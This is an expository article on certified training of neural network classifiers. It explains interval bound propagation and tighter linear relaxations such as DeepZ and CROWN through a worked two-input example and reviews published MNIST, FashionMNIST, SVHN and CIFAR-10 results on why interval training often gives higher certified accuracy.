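# Why training with loose interval bounds gives more certifiably robust networks than training with tighter relaxations

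## Interval bounds, tighter relaxations and certified training

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. A small change to the input can alter the prediction, even when a person would not notice the change. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Certified training is a group of methods for training networks so that a program can prove, one input at a time, that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of that input.

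The proofs use relaxations, which are rules that replace the exact set of values a layer can produce with a larger set of a simpler shape. If the larger set leads to no wrong prediction, neither does the exact one. The simplest relaxation keeps only one interval per neuron. Tighter relaxations also keep linear relations between neurons, and on an ordinary network they can be used to prove robustness for far more inputs. In most published experiments, however, training with intervals yields more provable robustness than training with tighter relaxations. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that tighter relaxations produce a training objective that is hard to optimize with gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. The other is that interval training changes the network until intervals describe it almost exactly, with some loss of accuracy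 on ordinary inputs. Both explanations depend on how each relaxation computes its bounds.

### Robustness, attacks and proofs

A network is robust at an input x with correct class t if it predicts t for every input whose coordinates all lie within ε (epsilon) of those of x. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any single coordinate, so the allowed inputs form a box centred on x with sides of length 2ε. Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.3 lets every pixel of a handwritten digit change at once by up to 30 percent of the range from black to white. Robustness means that, for every wrong class i, the difference zᵢ − zₜ between its logit and that of the correct class stays below zero throughout the box.

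Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy, which some papers call certified robustness, is the share of test inputs for which a proof method shows that the network is correct under every allowed perturbation. Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the proof method, since a network can be robust on an input even when a weak method fails to prove this.

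Attacks search the same box for inputs with high loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at some point in the box, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back into the box if the step has left it, and repeats. In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues built a training method that attacks each training example with PGD, then updates the weights on the input the attack finds. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst loss in the box, and lowering that bound guarantees nothing about the worst loss. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound, so if the bound is small, the worst loss is small too.

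A network with two inputs can illustrate the difference and all the relaxations below. Let the inputs a and b each range over [−1, 1], which is the box of radius ε = 1 around (0, 0). Two hidden units compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b), where ReLU(v) is v for positive v and 0 otherwise, and the output y is their sum. When a is larger than |b|, both units are active and y = 2a. When a is smaller than −|b|, both are off and y = 0. In between, one unit is active and y = a + |b|. The exact range of y over the box is [0, 2], and y reaches 2 everywhere on the edge a = 1. Suppose an attacker tries to maximize y by running PGD from a random point. Both units are off in a quarter of the box. The gradient there is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves and returns 0 instead of the true maximum of 2.

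Random restarts would fix that in two dimensions, but they may not in the hundreds of dimensions of an image. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an image of an eight on which 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts at ε = 0.1 found no error, while an exhaustive search found an allowed perturbation that makes the network classify the image as a two.

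PGD training also leaves networks that are hard to certify. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network this way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3. The network classified 98.2 percent of clean test images correctly and 91.0 percent under a PGD attack, but the best of the five relaxations they tried could certify only 11.9 percent. We can't tell from these figures how much of that gap comes from attacks that PGD missed and how much from proofs too weak to succeed. With certified training, the same architecture reached at least 69.8 percent certified accuracy at this radius, whichever of the five relaxations they trained with.

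### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP), also called box propagation, pushes one lower and one upper bound per neuron through the network, layer by layer. For the linear part of a layer it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre and its radius, meaning half its width. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, then a box with centre c and radius r becomes a box with

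centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. (The example network has no biases, so elsewhere the letter b stands for the input.) The absolute values arise because IBP takes the worst case for each incoming neuron separately, whatever the sign of its weight. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval: [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

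In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The sums a + b and a − b each have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, which gives the interval [−2, 2]. These bounds are exact, since each sum takes every value in that interval. The ReLUs turn both intervals into [0, 2], and adding them gives [0, 4] for y, which is twice as wide as the true range.

IBP loses precision in the last addition. For y to equal 4, both hidden units must equal 2, so a + b = 2 and a − b = 2. This gives a = 2, which is outside the box. The two units can each reach 2, but only at different inputs. A box cannot represent such dependencies, and in a deep network the errors accumulate from layer to layer. The smallest interval that contains every true output, here [0, 2], is the optimal box. The gap between it and the IBP interval matters later.

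### Linear relaxations and backsubstitution

The tighter methods bound each neuron by linear functions of the previous layer and keep those functions, whereas IBP keeps only numbers. The linear part of a layer needs no relaxation. Neither does a stable ReLU, which passes its input v through unchanged if the input's lower bound l ≥ 0 and outputs 0 if its upper bound u ≤ 0. An unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, has a kink at zero, so a relaxation has to enclose its graph between a lower line L(v) and an upper line U(v) for inputs between l and u.

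To bound a neuron deep in the network, a method works backwards through these lines, a procedure called backsubstitution. Suppose that a neuron is a weighted sum of hidden units hₖ with weights wₖ, and that unit k has input vₖ. For an upper bound, the method replaces each unit by its upper line where the weight is positive and by its lower line where the weight is negative:

Σ wₖhₖ ≤ Σ [ max(wₖ, 0) · Uₖ(vₖ) + min(wₖ, 0) · Lₖ(vₖ) ].

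Each vₖ is in turn a weighted sum of units one layer further back, so the step repeats until the bound is a single linear function of the network's input. The maximum of this function over the box is its value at the centre x plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Lower bounds work the same way with the two lines exchanged. Because the method collects all terms before it computes a numerical bound, contributions of opposite sign can cancel. IBP prevents this cancellation by taking absolute values at every layer.

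Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced DeepZ, which encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. With λ = u/(u − l), the bounds are

λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ λ(v − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. Because the slopes are equal, each neuron's output is a linear term plus a bounded error. The set of possible values therefore remains a zonotope, the image of a box under a linear map and a shift. Two other methods, CAP (the convex adversarial polytope) and Fast-Lin, give the same bounds. Jovanović (2022) groups them with DeepZ in *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training*.

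In the example both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 1/2. The first hidden unit lies between (a + b)/2 and (a + b)/2 + 1, and the second between (a − b)/2 and (a − b)/2 + 1. Taken separately, each unit gets the interval [−1, 2]. (An appendix by Jovanović and colleagues works through the same network and prints an upper bound of 1 here, having dropped the added 1; the slip does not reach the output.) In the sum the input b cancels:

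a ≤ y ≤ a + 2,

and since a runs from −1 to 1, DeepZ gives [−1, 3].

This interval and the IBP interval [0, 4] both have width 4, and neither contains the other. Cancelling b lowers the upper bound from 4 to 3, but the sloping lower line allows negative values, which a sum of two ReLUs can never take. We can therefore prove that y stays below 3.5 with DeepZ but not IBP, and that y stays above −0.5 with IBP but not DeepZ. DeepZ is usually tighter than IBP on real networks, but this is not guaranteed.

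*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which keeps DeepZ's upper line but tightens the weak lower line by letting its slope vary and choosing 0 or 1 for each neuron. The area between the lower line and the ReLU is u²/2 with slope 0 and l²/2 with slope 1, so CROWN uses slope 0 when |l| > u and slope 1 when u > |l|. DeepZ's lower line leaves an area of u|l|/2, which is never smaller than the area CROWN leaves. DeepPoly, described in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), uses the same rule and gives the same bounds.

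With slope 0 for both units, the lower bound on y in the example is 0 and the upper bound stays at 3, so CROWN gives [0, 3]. However, slopes 0 and 1 are tied in this example because |l| = u = 2. Jovanović and colleagues use slope 0 for ties, but the original CROWN rule uses slope 1. That would give y ≥ (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a, and the interval would widen to [−2, 3]. At the tie, slopes 0, 1/2 and 1 all leave the same area at each neuron, but the lower bounds on the output are 0, −1 and −2 respectively. Choosing the smallest area at each neuron is therefore a heuristic that does not guarantee the best bound on the network's output.

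Two hybrids fall between IBP and these methods. hBox treats an unstable ReLU as IBP does, with the constants 0 and u as its bounds, so the backsubstitution stops at that neuron. Everywhere else it keeps the exact linear relations, so its bounds are never looser than those of IBP. Both ReLUs in the example are unstable, so hBox returns [0, 4], the same as IBP. If 3 is added to the input of each hidden unit, the inputs lie in [1, 5], both ReLUs are stable, and y equals 2a + 6, with the exact range [4, 8]. hBox finds this range, while IBP gives [2, 10] because it still adds two separate intervals.

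CROWN-IBP (R) is a compromise that takes less computation than CROWN. CROWN needs bounds l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw any lines, and it gets them by running a separate backsubstitution from every hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimate that this takes about Ln times as long as an ordinary pass through a network with L layers of n neurons. CROWN-IBP (R) takes the hidden-layer bounds from IBP and runs a single CROWN backsubstitution from the output, which reduces that factor to roughly the number of classes.

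In the example, CROWN-IBP (R) agrees with CROWN because IBP is exact for the inputs of the first hidden layer. The two differ if the next layer has a unit that computes ReLU(y − 3), whose true value is always 0. CROWN bounds y above by 3, so it finds the unit stable and returns 0. CROWN-IBP (R) has only the IBP interval [0, 4] for y, so its computed range for the unit's input is [−3, 1] and the unit needs a relaxation. The upper line is y/4, backsubstitution bounds y above by a + 2, and the final interval is [0, 0.75].

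| Relaxation | Lower line, unstable ReLU | Upper line, unstable ReLU | Hidden-layer bounds from | Interval for y | Interval for ReLU(y − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range | – | – | – | [0, 2] | [0, 0] |
| IBP | 0 | u | IBP | [0, 4] | [0, 1] |
| hBox | 0 | u | backsubstitution | [0, 4] | [0, 1] |
| DeepZ | λv | λ(v − l) | backsubstitution | [−1, 3] | [0, 0] |
| CROWN | 0 if −l ≥ u, otherwise v | λ(v − l) | backsubstitution | [0, 3] | [0, 0] |
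| CROWN-IBP (R) | as CROWN | as CROWN | IBP | [0, 3] | [0, 0.75] |

### From bounds to a training loss

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, write in terms of logit differences:

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zₜ)),

with the sum running over all wrong classes i. The loss is close to zero when the correct logit is far above the others. Certified training puts the worst case into the same formula. For the correct class it inserts the lower bound on the logit, and for every other class the upper bound. No input in the box can produce a larger loss than these worst-case logits do. Every step in computing the bounds is an elementary operation on the weights, so gradient descent can work on the certified loss much as it works on the ordinary one.

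The example becomes a two-class classifier if y is the logit of the wrong class and the correct class has a constant logit of 3.5. At the unperturbed point (0, 0), the difference y − 3.5 is −3.5 and the loss is 0.03. The true worst case in the box is a difference of 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, with a loss of 0.20. DeepZ and CROWN give an upper bound of −0.5 on the difference, which proves robustness and gives a certified loss of 0.47. IBP gives an upper bound of +0.5, so it fails to prove robustness even though the network is robust, and the certified loss is 0.97. Gradient descent can lower the IBP loss by reducing the true worst-case difference or by changing the weights so that the bound is closer to it.

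Bounding the difference zᵢ − zₜ directly can give a tighter bound than bounding the two logits separately. If the wrong class has the logit y and the correct class has y + 1, the difference is −1 at every input, but separate IBP bounds of [0, 4] and [1, 5] allow a difference as large as 4 − 1 = 3. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last linear layer, so that the shared terms cancel before IBP takes absolute values. They also mix the certified loss with the ordinary one, and reduce the weight on the ordinary loss from 1 during training. In their experiments the weight fell to one half, which gave networks with better clean accuracy.

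Early in training, the IBP bounds are so loose that starting at the full radius makes training unstable. Zhang and colleagues (2019) report that pure interval training frequently diverges. Training therefore starts at ε = 0, where the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, and raises ε slowly to its target so that the weights can adjust while the bounds are still narrow.

The same paper introduced the name CROWN-IBP, for a training scheme that addresses the loose early bounds in a different way. The scheme mixes two bounds on the logit differences, one from IBP and one from the relaxation CROWN-IBP (R). In most of the paper's experiments, training starts with only the tighter bound and shifts to pure IBP as ε grows, so the last phase is interval training. The R, for relaxation, marks the case where the tighter bound is used throughout training. Only the results for CROWN-IBP (R) bear directly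 on whether a tighter bound makes a better training objective.

### Complete verification after training

A network doesn't have to be certified with the same bounds it was trained with. All the relaxations above are incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a true statement. A complete verifier settles every case given enough time. Branch-and-bound verifiers do this by splitting an unstable ReLU into two subproblems, one where the unit is active and one where it is off. Within each subproblem that unit is linear and needs no relaxation. The verifier bounds both subproblems and splits again wherever it still has no proof. In the example, two splits leave at most four cases, in which y equals 2a, a + b, a − b or 0. None of these exceeds 2, which proves that the classifier IBP failed to certify is robust. On a larger network the number of cases can double with every split, which makes the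 method far too slow to run inside the training loop.

Gowal and colleagues certified their networks this way because certified accuracy varies greatly with the verification method, and they wanted a fair comparison between networks trained on different bounds. They wrote the verification problem for each test image as a mixed-integer program, in which whole-number variables stand for the on or off state of the ReLUs, and gave a commercial solver ten minutes per image. If the time ran out, they used a linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as not robust. On one of their interval-trained networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, IBP alone certified 26.5 percent of the test images at ε = 8/255, and the solvers raised this only to 27.1 percent, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues obtained from Gowal and colleagues.

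## How interval training compares with tighter relaxations in experiments

### Early observations

Gowal and colleagues provided the first clear evidence that interval training could beat tighter relaxations. A few months earlier, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) had trained networks with several relaxations of different precision, including intervals and zonotopes. Gowal and colleagues concluded that better certified accuracy did not require bounds that took more computation, although results at the time seemed to indicate that it did.

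One experiment compared IBP with a training method by Eric Wong and colleagues that uses CAP, whose bounds equal those of DeepZ. Both sets of networks were certified with the exact solver. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, certified accuracy was 97.8 percent for IBP and 97.0 percent for CAP. At ε = 0.3, it was 92.0 percent for IBP and 73.1 percent for CAP. Under PGD attack, the CAP network misclassified 26.2 percent of the test images at this larger ε. No verifier could therefore have certified more than 73.8 percent, so weak proofs can't explain the gap.

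IBP's advantage over CAP was smaller or absent at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Gowal and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 50.0 percent for both methods, and Wong and colleagues had reported 53.9 percent for CAP in their own paper. At 8/255, IBP reached 32.0 percent and CAP 20.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues certified 26.7 percent at this radius on another interval-trained network, using IBP bounds alone, which is still more than the CAP figure.

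However, these experiments did not isolate the effect of the relaxation. On the smallest MNIST network, one epoch (a pass through the training data) took 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with CAP, even with a random approximation that speeds CAP up. Gowal and colleagues say they could train larger networks and try more settings because IBP needs little computation, and they could not train their largest network with CAP. IBP may have given better results because its bounds make a better training objective, or simply because it needs less computation.

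To look for a cause, Zhang and colleagues tracked the size of the weights in the second convolutional layer of a small MNIST network as they raised ε from 0 to 0.3 during training. They trained the network once with CAP and once with their hybrid CROWN-IBP scheme. The weights kept growing with CROWN-IBP, but with CAP they did not grow, and near ε = 0.2 they began to shrink while the certified error climbed. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear relaxations over-regularize the network at large radii, keeping the weights so small that the network lacks the capacity to fit the data. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one pair of training runs and the small weights could also be a symptom of training that had already gone wrong.

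### A controlled comparison of five relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues cite six papers from 2018 to 2021 that had noticed the effect, and they tested it under more equal conditions. They trained the same small networks with five methods, listed here from loosest to tightest on an ordinary MNIST network: IBP, hBox, CROWN-IBP (R), DeepZ and CROWN. They used the datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

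The dense network has five fully connected layers. The convolutional network has one convolutional layer followed by two fully connected ones, and the CIFAR-10 version has a second convolutional layer. CROWN needs so much memory that it limits the size of the networks in such a comparison, and it could not be used to train even the CIFAR-10 network. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, and each network is certified with the same relaxation used to train it.

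| Relaxation | MNIST dense, ε = 0.3 | MNIST conv., ε = 0.3 | FashionMNIST dense, ε = 0.3 | FashionMNIST conv., ε = 0.3 | SVHN conv., ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 conv., ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
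| CROWN | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP has the highest figure in five of the six columns, and CROWN-IBP (R) leads by 0.7 points in the other. On the MNIST convolutional network, IBP is 17.0 points ahead of DeepZ. But tighter relaxations don't always give worse results. hBox does almost as well as IBP on the MNIST convolutional network, but on the dense one it has the lowest figure, below the much tighter DeepZ.

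The MNIST columns give the fairest comparison because Jovanović and colleagues tuned the training settings thoroughly for every relaxation and trained every network for 200 epochs. For FashionMNIST they reused the MNIST settings. For SVHN and CIFAR-10 they started from settings in earlier papers, so training lengths differed widely. On SVHN, IBP and CROWN-IBP (R) trained for 2,200 epochs and the others for 100, although longer training did not improve the others. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 3,200 and 240 epochs, and hBox and DeepZ also used a random approximation of their bounds.

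Certifying each network with the relaxation used to train it is usually the best choice, even for IBP, whose bounds are loose. On the interval-trained MNIST convolutional network at ε = 0.3, IBP and hBox both certify 86.8 percent of the test images, while CROWN-IBP (R), DeepZ and CROWN certify at most 64.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on another interval-trained MNIST network at this radius, where IBP certified 89.3 percent, CROWN 34.7 percent and CAP 2.2 percent.

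Switching verifiers helps DeepZ-trained networks a little. CROWN raises the certified accuracy of the DeepZ-trained convolutional network from 69.8 to 74.0 percent, which is still far below 86.8 percent. (The DeepZ and CROWN headings in this part of the paper by Jovanović and colleagues appear to be swapped, since the figures match the main results only when exchanged. The figures here follow the corrected order.)

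The gap is much smaller when the same networks are attacked. Under PGD at ε = 0.3, the interval-trained convolutional network classifies 89.7 percent of the MNIST test images correctly and the DeepZ-trained one 87.0 percent, a gap of 2.7 points, compared with 17.0 points under certification. Much of the DeepZ deficit could therefore be robustness that the network has but DeepZ can't prove. Only a complete verifier could determine how much. Gowal and colleagues used one in their experiments and found that the CAP-trained network was actually less robust at this radius.

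### Smaller radii

Jovanović and colleagues focus on large perturbations in their main results, but their appendix also covers ε = 0.1 and 0.2 on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The next table compares the certified accuracy of IBP with that of DeepZ (the best of the four tighter relaxations) and the hybrid CROWN-IBP scheme.

| Dataset and network | ε | IBP | DeepZ | Best tighter relaxation | Hybrid CROWN-IBP |
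|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 0.1 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 (DeepZ) | 91.2 |
| MNIST, dense | 0.2 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 (DeepZ) | 86.0 |
| MNIST, dense | 0.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 | 70.5 (CROWN-IBP (R)) | 77.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 (DeepZ) | 94.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.2 | 91.3 | 88.8 | 89.5 (hBox) | 90.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.3 | 86.8 | 69.8 | 83.7 (hBox) | 86.6 |
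| FashionMNIST, dense | 0.1 | 67.9 | 70.2 | 70.2 (DeepZ) | 69.6 |
| FashionMNIST, dense | 0.2 | 57.9 | 51.6 | 56.4 (hBox) | 58.9 |
| FashionMNIST, dense | 0.3 | 40.4 | 35.0 | 41.1 (CROWN-IBP (R)) | 47.9 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 72.7 | 64.8 | 69.9 (CROWN-IBP (R)) | 72.1 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 0.2 | 61.4 | 53.4 | 57.4 (hBox) | 60.2 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 0.3 | 52.0 | 34.0 | 47.1 (hBox) | 50.9 |

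On the MNIST dense network, DeepZ beats IBP by 3.0 points at ε = 0.1 and by 2.7 points at 0.2, but trails it by 9.8 points at 0.3. CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) also beat IBP on this network at 0.1, with 91.6 and 90.6 percent. On the MNIST convolutional network, DeepZ leads only at 0.1, by 0.3 points. On the FashionMNIST convolutional network, IBP leads at every radius.

Jovanović and colleagues write that the paradox rarely appears at these two smaller radii. Their figures fit this at ε = 0.1, where IBP beats all four tighter relaxations on only one of the four networks, but at ε = 0.2 it beats them all on three.

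### Clean accuracy

On the MNIST dense network, DeepZ has higher clean accuracy than IBP at the radii where it has higher certified accuracy. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ correctly classifies 98.3 percent of the unperturbed images, compared with 94.8 percent for IBP, and at ε = 0.2 the figures are 95.0 and 92.6 percent. On the convolutional network at ε = 0.3, IBP has higher clean accuracy, at 95.9 percent compared with 92.5 percent for DeepZ. IBP has higher clean accuracy than DeepZ in all six columns of the main comparison at large radii.

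*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes IBP as better than more precise methods such as DeepPoly in both certified and clean accuracy. At the large radii, this is nearly right for CROWN, which gives the same bounds as DeepPoly. IBP has higher certified accuracy in all five settings that CROWN could handle and higher clean accuracy in four of them. But at ε = 0.1 on the MNIST dense network, CROWN does better on both measures, with 98.6 percent clean accuracy against 94.8 percent for IBP.

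The weight on the ordinary loss also affects these comparisons. On the MNIST convolutional network at 0.3, the best IBP run kept half of the weight on the ordinary loss until the end of training, whereas the best DeepZ and CROWN runs ended with none. On SVHN, CROWN-IBP (R) was the only relaxation that did best with half of the weight on the ordinary loss. It reached 65.8 percent clean accuracy, against 41.6 percent for IBP, and 37.2 percent accuracy under PGD attack, against 30.9 percent, but its certified accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

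### Random seeds and training settings

Training starts from random weights, so changing the random seed gives a somewhat different network even with the same settings. Jovanović and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the slower methods, so most of their results come from single runs. However, they ran IBP with ten seeds on the four MNIST and FashionMNIST networks at ε = 0.3.

| Network | IBP, main result | IBP, mean of ten seeds | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest | Best tighter relaxation, one run |
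|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 74.0 | 70.7 | 2.45 | 65.0 to 74.0 | 70.5 (CROWN-IBP (R)) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 86.8 | 86.1 | 0.56 | 85.0 to 86.8 | 83.7 (hBox) |
| FashionMNIST, dense | 40.4 | 41.5 | 1.82 | 38.8 to 45.0 | 41.1 (CROWN-IBP (R)) |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 52.0 | 51.3 | 0.86 | 50.0 to 52.2 | 47.1 (hBox) |

For both MNIST networks, the IBP result in the main comparison is the best of the ten runs. On the dense network, IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP (R) shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.2 when we use the mean of the ten runs instead, and three of them fall below the single CROWN-IBP (R) run. That comparison isn't quite fair either, because Jovanović and colleagues tuned the IBP settings on the seed that gave 74.0 percent, and the CROWN-IBP (R) run probably benefited from tuning in the same way. The result is just as close on the FashionMNIST dense network, the only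 network in the main comparison where a tighter relaxation came first. The IBP mean there is 0.4 points above the CROWN-IBP (R) result, and five of the ten IBP runs score higher than CROWN-IBP (R).

Jovanović and colleagues argue that allowing for two standard deviations around the IBP results would not change their conclusions. This holds for the convolutional networks, where even the worst IBP run beats every tighter relaxation. On the MNIST dense network, however, two standard deviations come to 4.9 points, which is more than IBP's reported lead over CROWN-IBP (R) but less than its 9.8-point lead over DeepZ.

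They also repeated the MNIST experiments with eleven changes to the training procedure, including four other ways of setting the initial weights, higher and lower learning rates, and smaller training sets. On the convolutional network, IBP stayed at least 8.4 points ahead of CROWN-IBP (R), DeepZ and CROWN with every change. hBox beat IBP twice, by 1.1 points with 10 percent of the training data and by 0.3 points with 50 percent.

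Results on the dense network were less stable. Doubling the learning rate cut IBP's certified accuracy from 74.0 to 61.1 percent but left CROWN-IBP (R) almost unchanged at 70.3 percent. With one of the alternative initializations, IBP led CROWN-IBP (R) by only 0.2 points. The order of the relaxations is fairly consistent, as Jovanović and colleagues say, but IBP's performance on the dense network depends heavily on tuning.

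### The hybrid CROWN-IBP defence

The hybrid scheme of Zhang and colleagues combines its two bounds in a weighted average. For each wrong class i, the training loss uses this lower bound on the margin zₜ − zᵢ:

m = (1 − β) · m(IBP) + β · m(CROWN-IBP (R)).

Both bounds are valid, so their average is too. Jovanović and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0 while raising ε to its target.

The hybrid beats pure interval training (IBP) on the dense networks at all three radii, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. At ε = 0.3, its single run beats the best of the ten IBP seeds on both datasets. On the MNIST and FashionMNIST convolutional networks, it is behind IBP at every radius, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. On SVHN it certifies 29.3 percent against 28.9 percent for IBP, and on CIFAR-10 it certifies 30.3 percent against 29.0 percent.

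Zhang and colleagues report larger gains in their own experiments. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the hybrid reached 93.0 percent certified accuracy, against 91.5 percent for IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached 54.0 percent against 44.1 percent, about the same as the 53.9 percent Wong and colleagues had reported with CAP. Part of the CIFAR-10 gap comes from the verifier. The 44.1 percent uses IBP bounds, whereas the exact solver certified 50.0 percent on the interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues.

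Because the hybrid ends with interval training, IBP works well for certifying its finished networks. On the MNIST convolutional network at 0.3, IBP certifies 86.6 percent of the test images for the hybrid-trained network, compared with 78.0 percent for CROWN-IBP (R). The tight bound seems to help mainly by making the start of training more reliable. Across changes to the initialization, regularization or learning rate on the dense network, the hybrid's results ranged only from 76.0 to 77.9 percent, while those of pure IBP ranged from 61.1 to 74.3 percent.

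### What the paradox asserts

The paradox concerns networks trained by gradient descent on the certified loss of a single relaxation and then certified with the same relaxation. IBP gives small ReLU networks higher certified accuracy than hBox, DeepZ or CROWN does at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and FashionMNIST and at ε = 8/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, although its lead over hBox on the FashionMNIST dense network is within the noise. IBP also beats CROWN-IBP (R) by 1.4 to 12.0 points on the convolutional networks, but it is unclear which is better on dense networks.

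IBP's advantage does not hold at every radius. At ε = 0.2, IBP leads on three of the four MNIST and FashionMNIST networks, but at ε = 0.1 it leads on only one, and DeepZ leads on the other three. Mao and colleagues' statement that methods based on IBP "consistently outperform" methods with more precise bounds is therefore too broad for the smaller radii.

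## Tightness of a relaxation and why it was expected to help training

IBP's lead at large radii is a paradox only if tighter relaxations should have produced better networks. Jovanović and colleagues call this a natural belief, but whether it is justified depends on what "tighter" means. Papers on certified training call one relaxation tighter than another either in a strict sense, if its bounds are never looser on any network, or in an empirical sense, if it certifies more inputs on a particular network that was tested.

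### Provable tightness

A relaxation that is tighter in the strict sense certifies every input that the looser one certifies, for any weights and radius. hBox is tighter than IBP in this sense because it differs from IBP only where it replaces an interval with an exact linear relation.

Few other pairs of relaxations can be ordered this way. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* compares IBP, hBox, CROWN-IBP (R) and DeepPoly, and lists only hBox as provably tighter than IBP. DeepZ and CROWN can give looser bounds than IBP because their lower bounding lines may fall below zero. Fixing CROWN's lower slope at 0 prevents this. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) call that version DeepPoly-0 in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* and count it as strictly more precise than IBP.

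A proof that one relaxation is tighter than another may hold only when both use the same hidden-layer bounds. The triangle relaxation combines DeepZ's upper line with both of CROWN's lower lines, 0 and v. This gives the smallest convex region that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU, so no method that relaxes neurons one at a time can be tighter with the same hidden-layer bounds. Yet Jovanović and colleagues point out that β-CROWN, a newer verifier, can certify more than the triangle relaxation on normally trained networks. β-CROWN also optimizes the slopes that determine its hidden-layer bounds, while the triangle relaxation in that comparison used fixed ones.

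### Tightness measured on a fixed network

For most pairs of relaxations, researchers can find out which is tighter only by measuring. Jovanović and colleagues trained a network without certified training, then tried to certify the test images at 100 radii. They plotted certified accuracy against radius for each relaxation and used the area under the curve as their measure of tightness.

If certified accuracy is in percent, the area under the curve divided by 100 is roughly the average radius up to which the relaxation certifies a test image, counting misclassified images as zero. This is because each image adds to the curve only up to the radius at which the relaxation certifies it. On a normally trained convolutional network for MNIST, the average is 0.007 for IBP, 0.030 for DeepZ and 0.034 for CROWN.

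The next table gives the areas for all eight measured networks. The small dense network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Areas in different rows are not comparable, because the largest radius was 0.07 for normal training, 0.15 for PGD training at ε = 0.1 and 0.4 for PGD training at ε = 0.3.

| Network | Training | IBP | hBox | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | normal | 0.73 | 1.76 | 2.15 | 3.00 | 3.36 |
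| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.76 | 4.20 | 9.21 | 9.77 |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, 0.3 | 1.94 | 10.45 | 8.85 | 20.97 | 22.75 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | normal | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | normal | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| MNIST, small dense | normal | 0.47 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 2.63 | 2.86 |
| MNIST, small dense | PGD, 0.1 | 0.63 | 2.70 | 2.73 | 6.21 | 6.74 |
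| MNIST, small dense | PGD, 0.3 | 2.22 | 11.44 | 13.55 | 21.57 | 22.63 |

CROWN is the tightest relaxation on every network, DeepZ is second and IBP is last. Jovanović and colleagues describe their conclusions as consistent across all eight networks, but hBox and CROWN-IBP (R) swap places on three of them. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* reports the same kind of measurement, with tightness values of 0.55 for IBP, 1.68 for CROWN-IBP (R) and 2.93 for DeepPoly.

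None of these eight networks was produced by certified training, so the ranking shows which relaxation is tightest before such training has changed the weights.

### The argument that tightness should help

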